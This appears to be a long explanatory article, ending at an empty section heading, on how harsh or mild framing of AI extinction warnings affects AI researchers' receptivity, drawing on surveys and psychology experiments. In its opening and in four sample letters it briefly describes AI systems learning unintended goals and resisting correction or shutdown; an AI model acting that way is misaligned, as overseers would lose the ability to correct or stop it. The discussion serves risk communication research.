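# How the framing of AI existential risk affects researchers' receptivity and the growth of advocacy coalitions

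## What is the claim that harsh warnings backfire, and what would show it to be true?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The usual worry is that companies will give more and more work to systems that pursue goals by themselves, that those goals will turn out to differ from what people wanted, and that by then the systems will be too capable for anyone to stop. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). By late 2026 the question had moved "from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate", according to *Large language models put existential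 risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

AI researchers disagree about how large the risk is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

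People who take the risk seriously also disagree about how to talk to everyone else. Some believe that harsh or combative warnings make researchers defensive and drive away allies the cause needs. Others believe that softened warnings fail to convey the danger and that blunt ones win more people over. Both claims are about cause and effect, so they are testable in principle.

### Framing, severity, blame and demand

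Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress and which words to use when making a claim. It affects experts too. Grace and colleagues asked some of the experts they surveyed how many years would pass before machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked the others how probable this was within 10, 20 or 50 years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

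Complaints about "harsh" or "alarmist" warnings usually don't distinguish between severity, blame, and demand. Severity is how bad and how likely the speaker says the outcome is. Blame is the extent to which the speaker says particular people, such as AI researchers, are doing wrong. Demand is what the speaker asks the audience to do or accept, from reading a paper to halting AI development.

In one week of September 2026, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic made much the same claim about the severity of AI risk but differed sharply on blame. Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of racing recklessly to build systems they could not control, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), agreed with him about the danger and put the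 chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. But Hubinger added that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", according to TechCentral.ie, in *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*.

What a warning calls for can vary just as freely. The 2023 statement is about extinction, but it blames no one and calls only for making the risk a priority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts from that statement and calls for every relevant company and government to halt the race. A researcher could consistently sign the statement and oppose the halt.

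### Why researchers are an unusual audience

Warnings about AI more or less have to persuade the researchers who develop it, whereas a public health campaign against smoking does not have to persuade the people who design cigarettes. This is because AI researchers occupy three positions at once.

When Coxon says that companies are gambling with people's lives, he is accusing AI researchers who used to be his colleagues. Journalists and legislators also consult researchers as experts, so a well-known professor who dismisses the warnings can undo a good deal of advocacy. Researchers would also have to work out how to make these systems controllable, since few outsiders have the training.

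Some are also accusers, as Coxon's case shows, and the rest do not share a single opinion. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed replies that 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024. In response to an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, while 5% named hype and about 11% named malicious use, the most common answer. This does not contradict the survey by Grace and colleagues, which asked for a probability, because a person can put a 10% chance on catastrophe and still worry more about disinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the probability question because it treats researchers as forecasters and leaves them no room to frame the risk in another way.

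The 3% matters more than the 10% for the argument about tone. It suggests that most researchers warned about extinction have not ranked it among their chief concerns, and are hearing from someone who thinks they should.

### Two chains of cause and effect

The backfire argument has four steps. First, a combative message threatens researchers by implying that their life's work is harmful or that they are bad people. Second, they become defensive, rejecting or avoiding the message because it threatens their freedom, self-image or group, whatever its merits. Third, they dismiss the argument and mark the people who make it as outsiders. Sociologists call this boundary work, the effort of established scientists to place certain people or ideas outside science. Fourth, the advocacy coalition (groups with partly different aims that coordinate over time to change policy) loses talent it needed and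 credibility with everyone who relies on researchers' judgment.

A reader's comment under the online essay *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues that calling people evil because they estimate a risk differently repels the many AI researchers who do not consider themselves evil and makes them less inclined to change their minds. The essay itself raises a broader concern that activists who tell two groups they are enemies make them more likely to behave as enemies, and that conflict between powerful groups can itself lead to catastrophe. Neither the essay nor the comment offers data.

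It is easy to find people who dismiss those warning about AI, but much harder to prove that harsh language is the reason. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes some of the warnings to incentives: firms want regulation to burden their competitors, founders want to impress investors, and fear attracts attention. The survey by Grace and colleagues used neutral language and accused nobody, yet some researchers distrusted its extinction questions because the organisation behind it had taken money from funders concerned with existential risk, as Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Unfamiliarity could also explain the dismissal, since people who have never encountered the argument may reject it whatever its tone. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts,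 found that many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Harsh language, distrust of the messenger and unfamiliarity can all lead researchers to dismiss the warnings, but the first calls for a gentler message, the second for a different messenger, and the third for a better explanation.

The argument for bluntness is that most listeners cannot inspect the danger for themselves, so they judge it partly by how the speaker behaves. A speaker who sounds calm and asks for little seems only moderately concerned. The listener therefore treats the danger as an ordinary problem with a new technology, and neither changes what they work on nor presses anyone else to act. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* gives the example of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and suggests that an ordinary listener would find it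 "fishy" for its backers to ask for annual reports if they really believed that everyone was going to die.

In a post quoted by TechCentral.ie, Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose their words in the press to sound sensible. If he is right, that would make matters worse, because outsiders would be taking their cue from statements in which the speakers deliberately understated their fear.

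This argument also has a weak step, because listeners do not always infer the size of a danger from the tone of the warning. A surgeon who describes a grave risk quietly may be more believable than one who shouts, and a researcher may take restraint as a mark of competence. Nothing in the argument rules out a mild start that leads to a franker conversation later.

The two chains can both be true, because the backfire argument begins mainly with blame, while the argument for bluntness begins with severity and demand. A speaker who described the full severity of the danger without accusing anyone might therefore avoid both failures. Whether anyone can do this is disputed, because a person who learns that their work may help to end humanity will probably hear an accusation even if the speaker makes none.

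### One warning in four versions

Suppose a safety researcher drafts different versions of a message to a doctoral student in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Every version makes the same technical point, that a program trained on reward can learn a goal its designers did not intend, and asks the student to read the same paper. The versions differ only in how severe the warning is and how much blame it assigns.

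- Mild: Agents trained on reward sometimes learn the wrong goal. As they become more capable, these failures will cost more and be harder to correct. Would you read this paper on the problem?
- Grave: Agents trained on reward sometimes learn the wrong goal. One that was capable enough could resist correction, and everyone on Earth could die. Would you read this paper on the problem?
- Mild and accusing: Agents trained on reward sometimes learn the wrong goal. These failures will cost more as agents improve, and people in your field who publish stronger agents without checking for them are being careless with other people's safety. Would you read this paper on the problem?
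- Grave and accusing: Agents trained on reward sometimes learn the wrong goal. One that was capable enough could kill everyone on Earth, and people in your field who go on building stronger agents are gambling with all our lives. Would you read this paper on the problem?

A writer who believes the grave version can send the mild letter without saying anything false, because it leaves out the worst outcome but does not deny it. Defenders of bluntness would still call the omission misleading.

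Those who fear a backfire expect the mild letter to do best, because it gives the student nothing to defend and sounds like an open problem in the student's own subject, which is what doctoral students are looking for. They expect the grave and accusing letter to do worst, with the student closing it and being a little slower to open the next message from anyone in AI safety. They also expect the mild but accusing letter to fail, because they think the accusation will put the student off even if the claim about danger is modest.

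They disagree about whether to send the grave letter without blame. Those against it think that talk of extinction itself puts off working scientists, and *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) gives them some support. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, describes AI researchers who avoid the subject of advanced future AI for fear of losing their respectability, and who remember earlier cycles of hype and disappointment. Such people, he writes, can resent the mere mention of long-term AI. On that view, a grave warning can make researchers defensive even without blame.

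Defenders of bluntness would rank the letters in nearly the reverse order. They predict that the mild letter will get a friendly reply and change nothing, because the student will treat the wrong-goal problem as one more bug and carry on with the thesis. They expect the grave letter to make students ask whether it is true, and some of those who ask to end up doing different work. They see little value in the mild and accusing letter, which scolds the reader without a serious enough reason. They too disagree about the grave and accusing letter. Some would cut the accusation as needless and off-putting. Others think it makes the severity credible. One commenter under *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues that nobody will believe in your concern if you cannot call the people building the technology your enemies.

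Another commenter in the same discussion distinguishes between telling people that they are doing a bad thing and telling them that they are the sort of person who does bad things. The commenter fears that the second kind of blame may lead them to accept the description and act on it, and may persuade bystanders that talking to them is pointless. The accusing letters above mostly use the first kind, since they object to conduct.

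The two camps may also be measuring different outcomes. Suppose the grave and accusing letter annoys 90 students in 100 and persuades five to change their thesis topic, while the mild letter pleases 90 and persuades one. The backfire camp can point to the annoyance and its opponents to the five changed topics, and both will be right. Whether four more changed topics are worth the annoyance depends on what the annoyed students do afterwards.

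### Baum's account of how to motivate researchers

Baum (2017) gives the fullest early treatment of the question in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*. He asks how to get developers to choose designs that are good for society, and he uses "beneficial AI" to cover present-day systems as well as possible superintelligent ones. He writes about the social challenge of getting people to use such designs rather than the technical challenge of inventing them.

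He divides the available measures into two types. Extrinsic measures, such as government regulations and institutional policies, come from outside the research community. They can be constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, or incentives, which make some designs more attractive than others. They are needed only if developers do not want to choose beneficial designs, so they generally require a way to check compliance and punish breaches. Intrinsic measures aim to make developers want beneficial designs.

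Most earlier writing had dealt with extrinsic measures. Baum's main contribution is to point out that these have an intrinsic side, because people react to a rule and their reaction can determine whether it works. His example of a good reaction is to the law that makes dog owners clean up after their dogs, which owners generally obey even though the authorities rarely enforce it. His example of a bad one is to a proposed constitutional amendment against burning the American flag. Some people believe it would lead to more flag burning, because burning a flag would then become a protest against government repression of speech. If they are right, the amendment would be worse than no measure at all. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) apply this to AI in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, writing that researchers who resent a regulation would start looking for ways around it.

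Outside pressure affects behaviour directly and also through the attitude it creates. It backfires when the effect through attitude is negative and outweighs the direct effect. The person who issues a harsh warning usually has no power to compel anyone, so the warning has little direct effect to offset a bad reaction.

Baum's intrinsic measures include social norms within AI communities, messages from people whom developers respect, framings that make beneficial AI more appealing, and stigma against AI that is not beneficial. Everitt, Lea and Hutter list several in more practical terms:

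- Researchers who openly promote safe AI can form groups and hold conferences, so that caring about safety becomes normal.
- Organisations that want safe AI and control funding, such as car manufacturers and the military, can act as allies.
- Advocates can stop describing advanced AI as a race with a winner, and stress that a hurried race is likely to produce a very unsafe system.
- They can present AI researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things, and assure them that safety work does not threaten their jobs.
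- They can get researchers to say publicly that they care about safety, and remind them when they fall short. The discomfort of the mismatch may lead the researchers to care in earnest.

The advice to treat researchers as good people applies the backfire argument. But other methods on the list involve disapproval or blame. Baum counts stigma among the things that can motivate developers. Reminding people of a promise they have broken is blame by most definitions, although it holds them to a standard they chose for themselves. These methods differ from the accusing letters mainly in their target and their source. In Baum's summary, the stigma falls on a kind of AI rather than a kind of person, and a norm works because it comes from colleagues.

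None of this tests the claim that harsh warnings backfire. Baum says there had been little research on promoting beneficial AI, and he borrows from better-studied areas such as environmental protection. The flag-burning case is a prediction about a law that does not exist. His paper gives good reason to take researchers' reaction seriously but does not show how large it is.

### What good evidence would look like

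A convincing test would randomly assign people to hear a harsh or a gentle warning. Otherwise, the two audiences differ before they hear anything. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large such differences can be. Before a Harvard event on the subject, attendees' average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a closely similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. A message that changed the attendees' views may therefore have no effect on sceptics.

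A test of the claim should use AI researchers as subjects, because the backfire argument depends on the warning accusing its audience, and harsh warnings accuse researchers rather than the public. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies public communication, included 8,255 people from across the United States in the research behind *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), partly through survey experiments on a nationally representative sample. That is a sound way to learn about the American public, but it doesn't show how researchers respond to being accused.

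Random assignment among researchers is feasible, since Grace and colleagues did it with the wording of their survey questions. Their results also show why a trial should change one thing at a time. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. These events sound nearly identical, but the forecasts for a 50% chance were 2047 and 2116. The gap of about 70 years may be a framing effect, but the two sets of questions also differed in their instructions and in what respondents answered just before, so the survey team could not say what caused it. A wording that shifts one belief also doesn't necessarily shift another. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that four wordings of the question about extinction or similar outcomes produced medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%.

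A trial of the four letters would therefore hold the demand, the sender and the length constant. It would also need to be large, because few people change course after one message. Suppose that 4% of students who get a blameless letter later come to a safety seminar, against 2% of those who get an accusing one. The standard formula for comparing two proportions, with the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, gives the number needed in each group:

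n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

Four groups of that size come to about 4,550 people. A trial that only compared blame with no blame could pool the two levels of severity and would need half as many. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors to get 4,260 usable responses. In either design, the organisers would have to count everyone they wrote to, including those who never replied, because the backfire argument is about researchers who would delete the message in irritation.

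The hardest choice is what to measure. Receptivity is a person's willingness to hear an argument, take it seriously, change their mind and act on it, and a message can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next. Asking whether people liked what they read is the easiest measure but the least informative. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that when the researcher Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022, machine learning researchers preferred technical material written by their peers to philosophical material. That finding is useful for choosing a reading list, but it doesn't show that the material changed anyone's mind. A student may enjoy the mild letter and forget it within days, or resent the grave one and still be thinking about its argument months later. A good trial would check after six months or a year whether people had read further,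 gone to a seminar, applied for a safety post or changed the subject of their research.

The backfire claim would be strongly supported if accusing letters persuaded fewer recipients than blameless letters of equal severity, and also made recipients think worse of other safety advocates who had not written to them. If the accusing letters annoyed more people but persuaded just as many, that would count against the claim, at least for individuals. Such a trial could not test the last step of the chain, in which a whole coalition loses its standing. Nor could it test lock-in, the supposed lasting effect of a first framing on how an audience hears later versions of the same argument. Evidence on both has to come from the history of fields that met hostility early on.

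## Why might criticism make experts defensive?

The second step of the backfire argument is that a researcher who feels threatened rejects a warning whatever its merits. Psychologists have studied this reaction for decades, mostly in students and the general public, and have found several separate causes. An order can threaten people's freedom, an outsider's criticism can threaten their group, and a moral accusation can threaten their opinion of themselves. A warning can be frightening without doing any of these things, and research on health campaigns suggests that frightening messages usually persuade.

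### Controlling language

Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that someone has threatened or taken away. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966, and *A 50-Year Review of Psychological Reactance Theory* (Rosenberg and Siegel, 2018) reviews its development in social psychology, clinical psychology and communication research. A smoker who reads that he must quit may dispute the leaflet's claims, get angry with its author, or light a cigarette to show that he can.

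Experimenters usually test for reactance by giving two groups the same advice in different words. One group reads controlling language, such as "must" or "have to", and the other reads softer wording, such as "could" or "consider". *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2026) combines 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Controlling language raised reactance (r = 0.20) and anger (r = 0.21), where r is a correlation from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated. Angrier readers were harder to persuade (r = −0.23).

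Those links are modest, and the loss of persuasion they imply is smaller still. Suppose that controlling language does its damage only through anger, and that the anger causes the loss rather than merely accompanying it. The effect of the language on persuasion is then roughly:

0.21 × (−0.23) ≈ −0.05

If half of all readers were persuaded, they would include about 47.5% of those who read the controlling version and 52.5% of those who read the gentler one. An advocate writing to thousands of researchers might well care about a difference of five percentage points, but the controlling version would still persuade most of the people who could be persuaded.

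*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and found that results varied widely across studies, partly with participants' age and gender. In *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, Petrova (2026) reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but weak, and that the number of threatening phrases in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. Some messages used in laboratory studies are harsher than anything a campaign would print. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* gives the example of an organ donation message that began "Stop the denial!" and told readers what a reasonable person would do.

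In a warning about AI, reactance should depend mainly on what the warning demands. "You must stop training stronger agents" restricts what a researcher may do, while "Stronger agents could kill everyone" doesn't, although a researcher may suspect that a ban will follow. *Message effects on psychological reactance* offers weak support for this, having found no detectable difference in reactance between messages that stressed losses and messages that stressed gains (r = −0.02). The support is weak because a leaflet about the harms of not exercising is very different from a warning about extinction.

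A message can also provoke some reactance and still do more good than harm. Several studies had suggested that telling American conservatives how widely scientists agree about climate change might provoke reactance. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments on such messages, with 19,200 participants, and found a small positive effect on climate attitudes overall.

### Criticism from outsiders

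Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, had Australians read a script in which a speaker either praised or criticised Australia, and told some readers that the speaker was Australian and others that the speaker was foreign. Readers tolerated criticism from a fellow Australian surprisingly well but became defensive when a foreigner said the same thing. University students reacted the same way to criticism of students. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect. A further experiment traced the effect to readers seeing criticism from a group member as more constructive and more legitimate.

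Outsiders who criticize a group do not seem to gain much from knowing it well or arguing well. Matthew Hornsey said in the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (2004) that foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met as much defensiveness as foreigners who had never been there. *Shooting the messenger* (Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor, 2013) found that better arguments improved the reception of critics from inside the group but not of critics from outside it. If AI researchers react the same way, an advocate they regard as an outsider could spend years learning machine learning and still get no better hearing.

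The early studies probably exaggerated the effect. Thürmer and McCrea (2025) report in *Data from Message Source Effects on Rejection and Costly Punishment of Criticism* that these studies typically found differences of between 0.63 and 1.0 standard deviations in how people rated the criticism and the critic. But they had earlier judged, in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* (2021), that most of the classic studies had too few participants. Small studies are more likely to be published when chance has inflated their results.

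Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025), in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*, ran a much bigger test with 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan, and had their plan peer-reviewed before collecting any data. Each participant read four hostile comments about people from a particular country, some attributed to a compatriot of those people and some to a foreigner. The participants rated each comment and then decided how many bonus lottery tickets to give its writer. They received half as many tickets as they gave, so punishing the writer left them with fewer tickets too.

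When the comment was about their own country, participants rated it 0.32 standard deviations less constructive if it came from a foreigner. They also found it more threatening (by 0.19 standard deviations) and gave the writer fewer tickets (by 0.20). If people's reactions follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.2 means that about 58 people in 100 treat the outsider worse than the insider and 42 do not.

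Canadian and Japanese participants also objected to outsiders' criticism of a country that was not their own, slightly more strongly than to such criticism of their own country. This reaction was weak or absent in China. For a coalition, the result raises the possibility that an outsider who attacks AI researchers will lose standing even with people who have no connection to the field.

The comments in this experiment, however, were insults that called whole nations dim-witted, dishonest or lazy without giving evidence, so the results are weak evidence of how people receive criticism that comes with reasons. *Rules of engagement* (Adelman and Verkuyten, 2019) tested something a little closer to political advocacy. In three experiments, 808, 404 and 369 Dutch adults read about a man who had put up a poster blaming either the Dutch or refugees for problems with the reception of refugees in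 the Netherlands. Participants agreed more with the man when he blamed his own group, by between 0.26 and 0.36 standard deviations.

In the two experiments that measured how constructive and well informed the man seemed, this gap nearly disappeared once Adelman and Verkuyten controlled for those perceptions. Outsiders might therefore be better received if they showed good intentions and knowledge in other ways, although Hornsey's foreigners gained nothing from actually knowing Australia. People may infer a critic's knowledge from his group membership and pay little attention to his record, which would reconcile these results. Insiders also struggled to win agreement. In the largest of the three experiments, agreement with a man who blamed his own group averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale, below the midpoint.

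### How outsiders can get a better hearing

*Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* (Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers, 2024) summarises earlier experiments on how people respond to criticism from outsiders. Outsiders got a better reception when they admitted to having the same faults as the people they were criticising, or when members of the criticised group took up the criticism themselves.

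A third remedy is for critics to say why they are criticising. Rösler and her co-authors tested this by having 44 Dutch participants repeatedly divide a hypothetical €20 between themselves and a charity. After a selfish choice, the participant received a one-word verdict such as "uncooperative", supposedly from someone whose attitude to sharing money was similar to or different from their own. When the senders gave no reason, participants rated the intentions of dissimilar senders about 0.7 points worse on a seven-point scale and thought their verdicts slightly less fair. When the senders stated their intentions, neither difference was detectable.

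Participants also thought the verdict was fairer if the sender wanted to help them than if the sender claimed to be a better person, but only by a quarter of a point. Even when the sender stated their intentions, participants rated the fairness of these verdicts at about 2.3 out of 7. Explaining one's motives may therefore stop people from assuming the worst without making them welcome the criticism.

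Insiders can lose their advantage. Adelman and Verkuyten cite earlier work in which people stopped favouring an insider whom the experimenters had described as only weakly attached to the group. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic, has an insider's knowledge, but it is unclear whether his former colleagues still see him as one of their own. They might take his resignation in protest as a sign of either disloyalty or deep concern.

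### Moral criticism

What the critic objects to also matters. The closest thing to evidence about professionals comes from Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2021), in *Don't tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve*. They asked workers in many sectors to recall times when someone at work, other than their boss, had criticised them. The critic was either from the person's own group, such as their team, or from elsewhere in the workplace. The criticism was either of the person's competence, for example slow or careless work, or of their morals, for example dishonesty or letting colleagues do more than their share.

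In the first study, 196 participants were more likely to have accepted criticism and changed their behaviour if it came from their own group (an average of 3.9, against 3.2 otherwise, on a seven-point scale). Whether the criticism was about morals or competence made no reliable difference to this measure. In the second study, 385 people each recalled one criticism of their morals and one of their competence, which allows a more sensitive comparison. This time criticism of competence was more effective (3.4 against 2.9), and people thought worse of critics who had questioned their morals.

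These were memories of real incidents, so the two kinds of criticism may have differed in other ways, such as how often the critic was right. Still, the distinction is useful for anyone who wants to criticise AI researchers. A critic who says "Your tests would not catch an agent that had learned the wrong goal" is questioning their competence, while one who says "You are gambling with all our lives" is questioning their morals. Both critics are blaming the researchers, but the first gives them something to fix.

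Moral feeling does not always make people defensive. In the first workplace study, people who felt more guilt and shame were more likely to have accepted the criticism and acted on it, while those who felt other negative emotions were less likely to. The 2021 paper also describes an earlier experiment in which participants who believed that a test of social bias measured their moral values showed less bias than those who believed it measured their ability to learn. People may live up to a moral standard set before they act, but defend themselves when condemned for what they have already done. If so, telling a student at the start of a thesis that lives may depend on the work could have a very different effect from telling a professor that twenty years of papers have put lives at risk.

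People can also feel reproached when nobody has criticised them. In 2012 the psychologists Julia Minson and Benoît Monin published experiments on "do-gooder derogation", the tendency to disparage people who act on moral principle. Meat eaters rated vegetarians less favourably after imagining what vegetarians thought of meat eaters' morals. By analogy, a scientist who quietly leaves AI research on ethical grounds may irritate the colleagues who stay. This lends some support to those who doubt that anyone can describe how severe the danger is without seeming to accuse the people who build AI.

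### Self-affirmation

If people resist moral criticism because it threatens their self-image, strengthening that self-image beforehand should reduce their resistance. Psychologists test this with self-affirmation exercises, in which people reflect on a value, quality or relationship that matters to them. The topic need not relate to the criticism. Cardiff University's *Group membership, moral criticism and self-affirmation* explains that criticism hurts most when it seems to call a person's whole worth into question, and that the exercise reminds people that it does not.

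*The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015), a meta-analysis of 144 experimental tests, found small average improvements in people's acceptance of health messages, their intentions and their behaviour. Results are less consistent on moral questions. In two experiments, British meat eaters who had done a self-affirmation exercise judged eating animals more harshly, but a larger preregistered experiment with 719 people did not reproduce the result.

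Across four experiments, *When self-affirmations reduce defensiveness* (2010) found that the exercise worked only if people did it before they had reached a defensive conclusion. If a letter opens with an accusation, a compliment at the end probably comes too late. Even an earlier compliment might not work, because participants in these experiments chose and described their own values, whereas a compliment comes from the critic and may look like flattery. This research is consistent with the advice in *AGI Safety Literature Review* to treat AI researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things, but does not test it.

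### Fear

Fear appeals are messages that try to change people's behaviour by frightening them. Kim Witte and Mike Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that strong appeals persuade better than weak ones. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues reached the same general conclusion in a larger meta-analysis in 2015. These findings are evidence against the view that severe messages inherently backfire.

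But Witte and Allen also found that fear could lead people to avoid the subject or resist the message. Strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also persuaded people that they could do something effective, and produced the most defensiveness when the message did not.

Witte's extended parallel process model (1992) explains defensiveness as the result of two judgments people make when they receive a warning. They first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they do nothing. If it frightens them, they judge whether the recommended remedy would work and whether they are capable of carrying it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger by following the advice. Otherwise they try to control their fear by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

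On this model, a severe warning does harm when the threat seems greater than people's ability to reduce it. A smoker can lower his own risk of cancer by quitting, but a doctoral student who learns that AI may kill everyone on Earth cannot lower that risk much alone. The only step proposed in the grave letter from the previous section is to read a paper, which is easy but hardly seems a way to prevent extinction. The model therefore predicts that some students who find the letter frightening will talk themselves out of believing it. Adding that catastrophe is nearly certain makes this worse, because nothing the student does would then seem to matter. An equally grave letter could be more effective if it named a research group that needed the student's skills and explained what their work would achieve.

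Fear appeals about health differ from warnings about AI because most smokers already accept that smoking causes cancer, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. A researcher who thinks extinction very unlikely may never become frightened, and so may stop at the model's first judgment. Such a researcher is indifferent rather than defensive, and the remedy is a better argument about the danger.

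### Severity and blame in the four letters

The experiments give more reason to expect harm from outsiders' blame than from the severity of a warning. Without an accusation, the grave letter mainly risks giving the student too little to do. If an outsider adds that people in the student's field are gambling with everyone's lives, the student faces a moral accusation from someone they are inclined to distrust. Both the accusation and the distrust tend to make criticism less effective.

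The sender could keep most of the criticism and provoke less resistance. A respected researcher in reinforcement learning could sign the letter, and it could say "we" instead of "people in your field". Thürmer and McCrea's published wording shows that in the experiment in Canada, China and Japan, the comments attributed to insiders said "we" and those attributed to outsiders said "they". Some of the insiders' advantage may therefore have come from sharing the blame. The letter could also criticize the lack of safety tests rather than the character of those who fail to run them. Each change would probably help a little, but nobody has shown that the benefits add up.

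These results cannot settle the dispute between the two camps, partly because most of the experiments only measured people's opinions of a message or its author within minutes of their reading it. The workplace studies covered changes in behaviour, but relied on self-reports.

The experiments also do not address Baum's point about respectability, which is a fear of what colleagues will think. We cannot infer how someone would respond to a message in front of their department from whether it frightens or reassures them in private.

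### Do the results apply to AI researchers?

None of these experiments put scientists under public criticism, so applying them to AI researchers means arguing by analogy. The participants were not all undergraduates. Their average age was 47 in the experiment in Canada, China and Japan, and a little over 50 in the Dutch poster experiments. But most of them were reacting to remarks about their nationality, which, unlike a profession, they had not chosen and did not earn a living from.

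Researchers may be less defensive than these participants. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* reports that older people show less reactance than younger ones, so experiments on students may overstate the reactions of senior scientists, though perhaps not those of their doctoral students. Scientists also receive harsh criticism from anonymous reviewers throughout their careers. And they can check technical arguments themselves, so the quality of an outsider's case might influence them more than it influenced the participants in the experiment by Esposo and colleagues.

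On the other hand, researchers might be more defensive because they chose their field and their income and reputation depend on it. Song, Zuo and Wen (2020) found in Chinese experiments that people who identified strongly with their group reacted worse to an outsider's negative judgment and afterwards did more to support the group. If this holds generally, the researchers most devoted to AI would respond to criticism by doing more to support the field. However, Thürmer and colleagues found no consistent effect of identification in their much larger sample. Gender may also matter. Petrova reports some signs in the health studies that reactance reduces persuasion more among men, and most AI researchers are men.

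Perhaps the greatest difference is that nationality is usually obvious, while membership of a scientific field is open to dispute. AI researchers themselves decide whether someone who works on AI safety and publishes at machine learning conferences counts as a colleague or an intruder. Their stated preference for material by other machine learning researchers suggests that they care about the distinction. An angry researcher can therefore declare that the critic was never really a member of the field, which an angry Australian could not easily do to a fellow Australian. Because of this boundary work, one harsh exchange could do lasting damage, since better arguments may no longer help once researchers have classed someone as an outsider.

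## How do AI researchers respond to different messages?

A few studies have presented AI researchers with arguments about AI risk. Most are small, and most took place in 2022 or 2023, when AI systems could do far less than they can now. None was designed to test how researchers react to an accusation. The studies are more useful for judging how researchers' responses depend on how severe a warning is, who gives it and what kind of argument it contains.

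### What researchers liked to read

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave about 28 researchers the same eight introductions to AI safety. They selected the researchers at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences. Participants went through the essays, blog posts and talks in a fixed order, which took about three and a half hours. They rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

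Of the eight pieces, participants liked best a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. A talk by Vael Gates on what researchers think about the future of AI came next, along with an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman urging colleagues in his area to engage with safety. An article by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did worst. Carlsmith's talk, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", scored lowest and was the most direct about existential risk.

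In their written comments, participants repeatedly asked for empirical evidence and for material by AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on existential risk or fears. Gates and Burns noted that Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces were popular with effective altruists, members of a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into AI safety. They concluded that advocates needed more technical introductions by machine-learning researchers and more lists of problems newcomers could start on immediately.

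These ratings fit the backfire argument, but they cannot show that talk of extinction put people off. Carlsmith and Steinhardt differed in profession and style of argument as well as in how openly they discussed extinction. Carlsmith's piece was a 37-minute talk, and participants reached it straight after Steinhardt's posts. They also knew who had written each piece.

The fixed order is itself a problem. One reader of the study suggested that someone who reads Carlsmith's argument first may judge everything afterwards differently from someone who reads it last. If so, a different order might have produced different ratings. The ratings are also imprecise. The average rating for how much people liked the posts was 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates, but another reader calculated that chance alone would produce a gap that large about 29% of the time.

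Gates and Burns did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. A third reader asked about this and noted that some of the better-liked pieces were less insistent about existential risk. The reader thought gentler introductions might well be more persuasive, but might also lead researchers to work on topics that matter less for preventing a catastrophe. Someone who favors blunt messages can therefore accept the study's results. Participants also gave Carlsmith and Cotra the lowest ratings for agreement, but someone who went from dismissing extinction to giving it a 5% chance may still disagree with a speaker who thinks it is much more likely.

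### What happened in conversation

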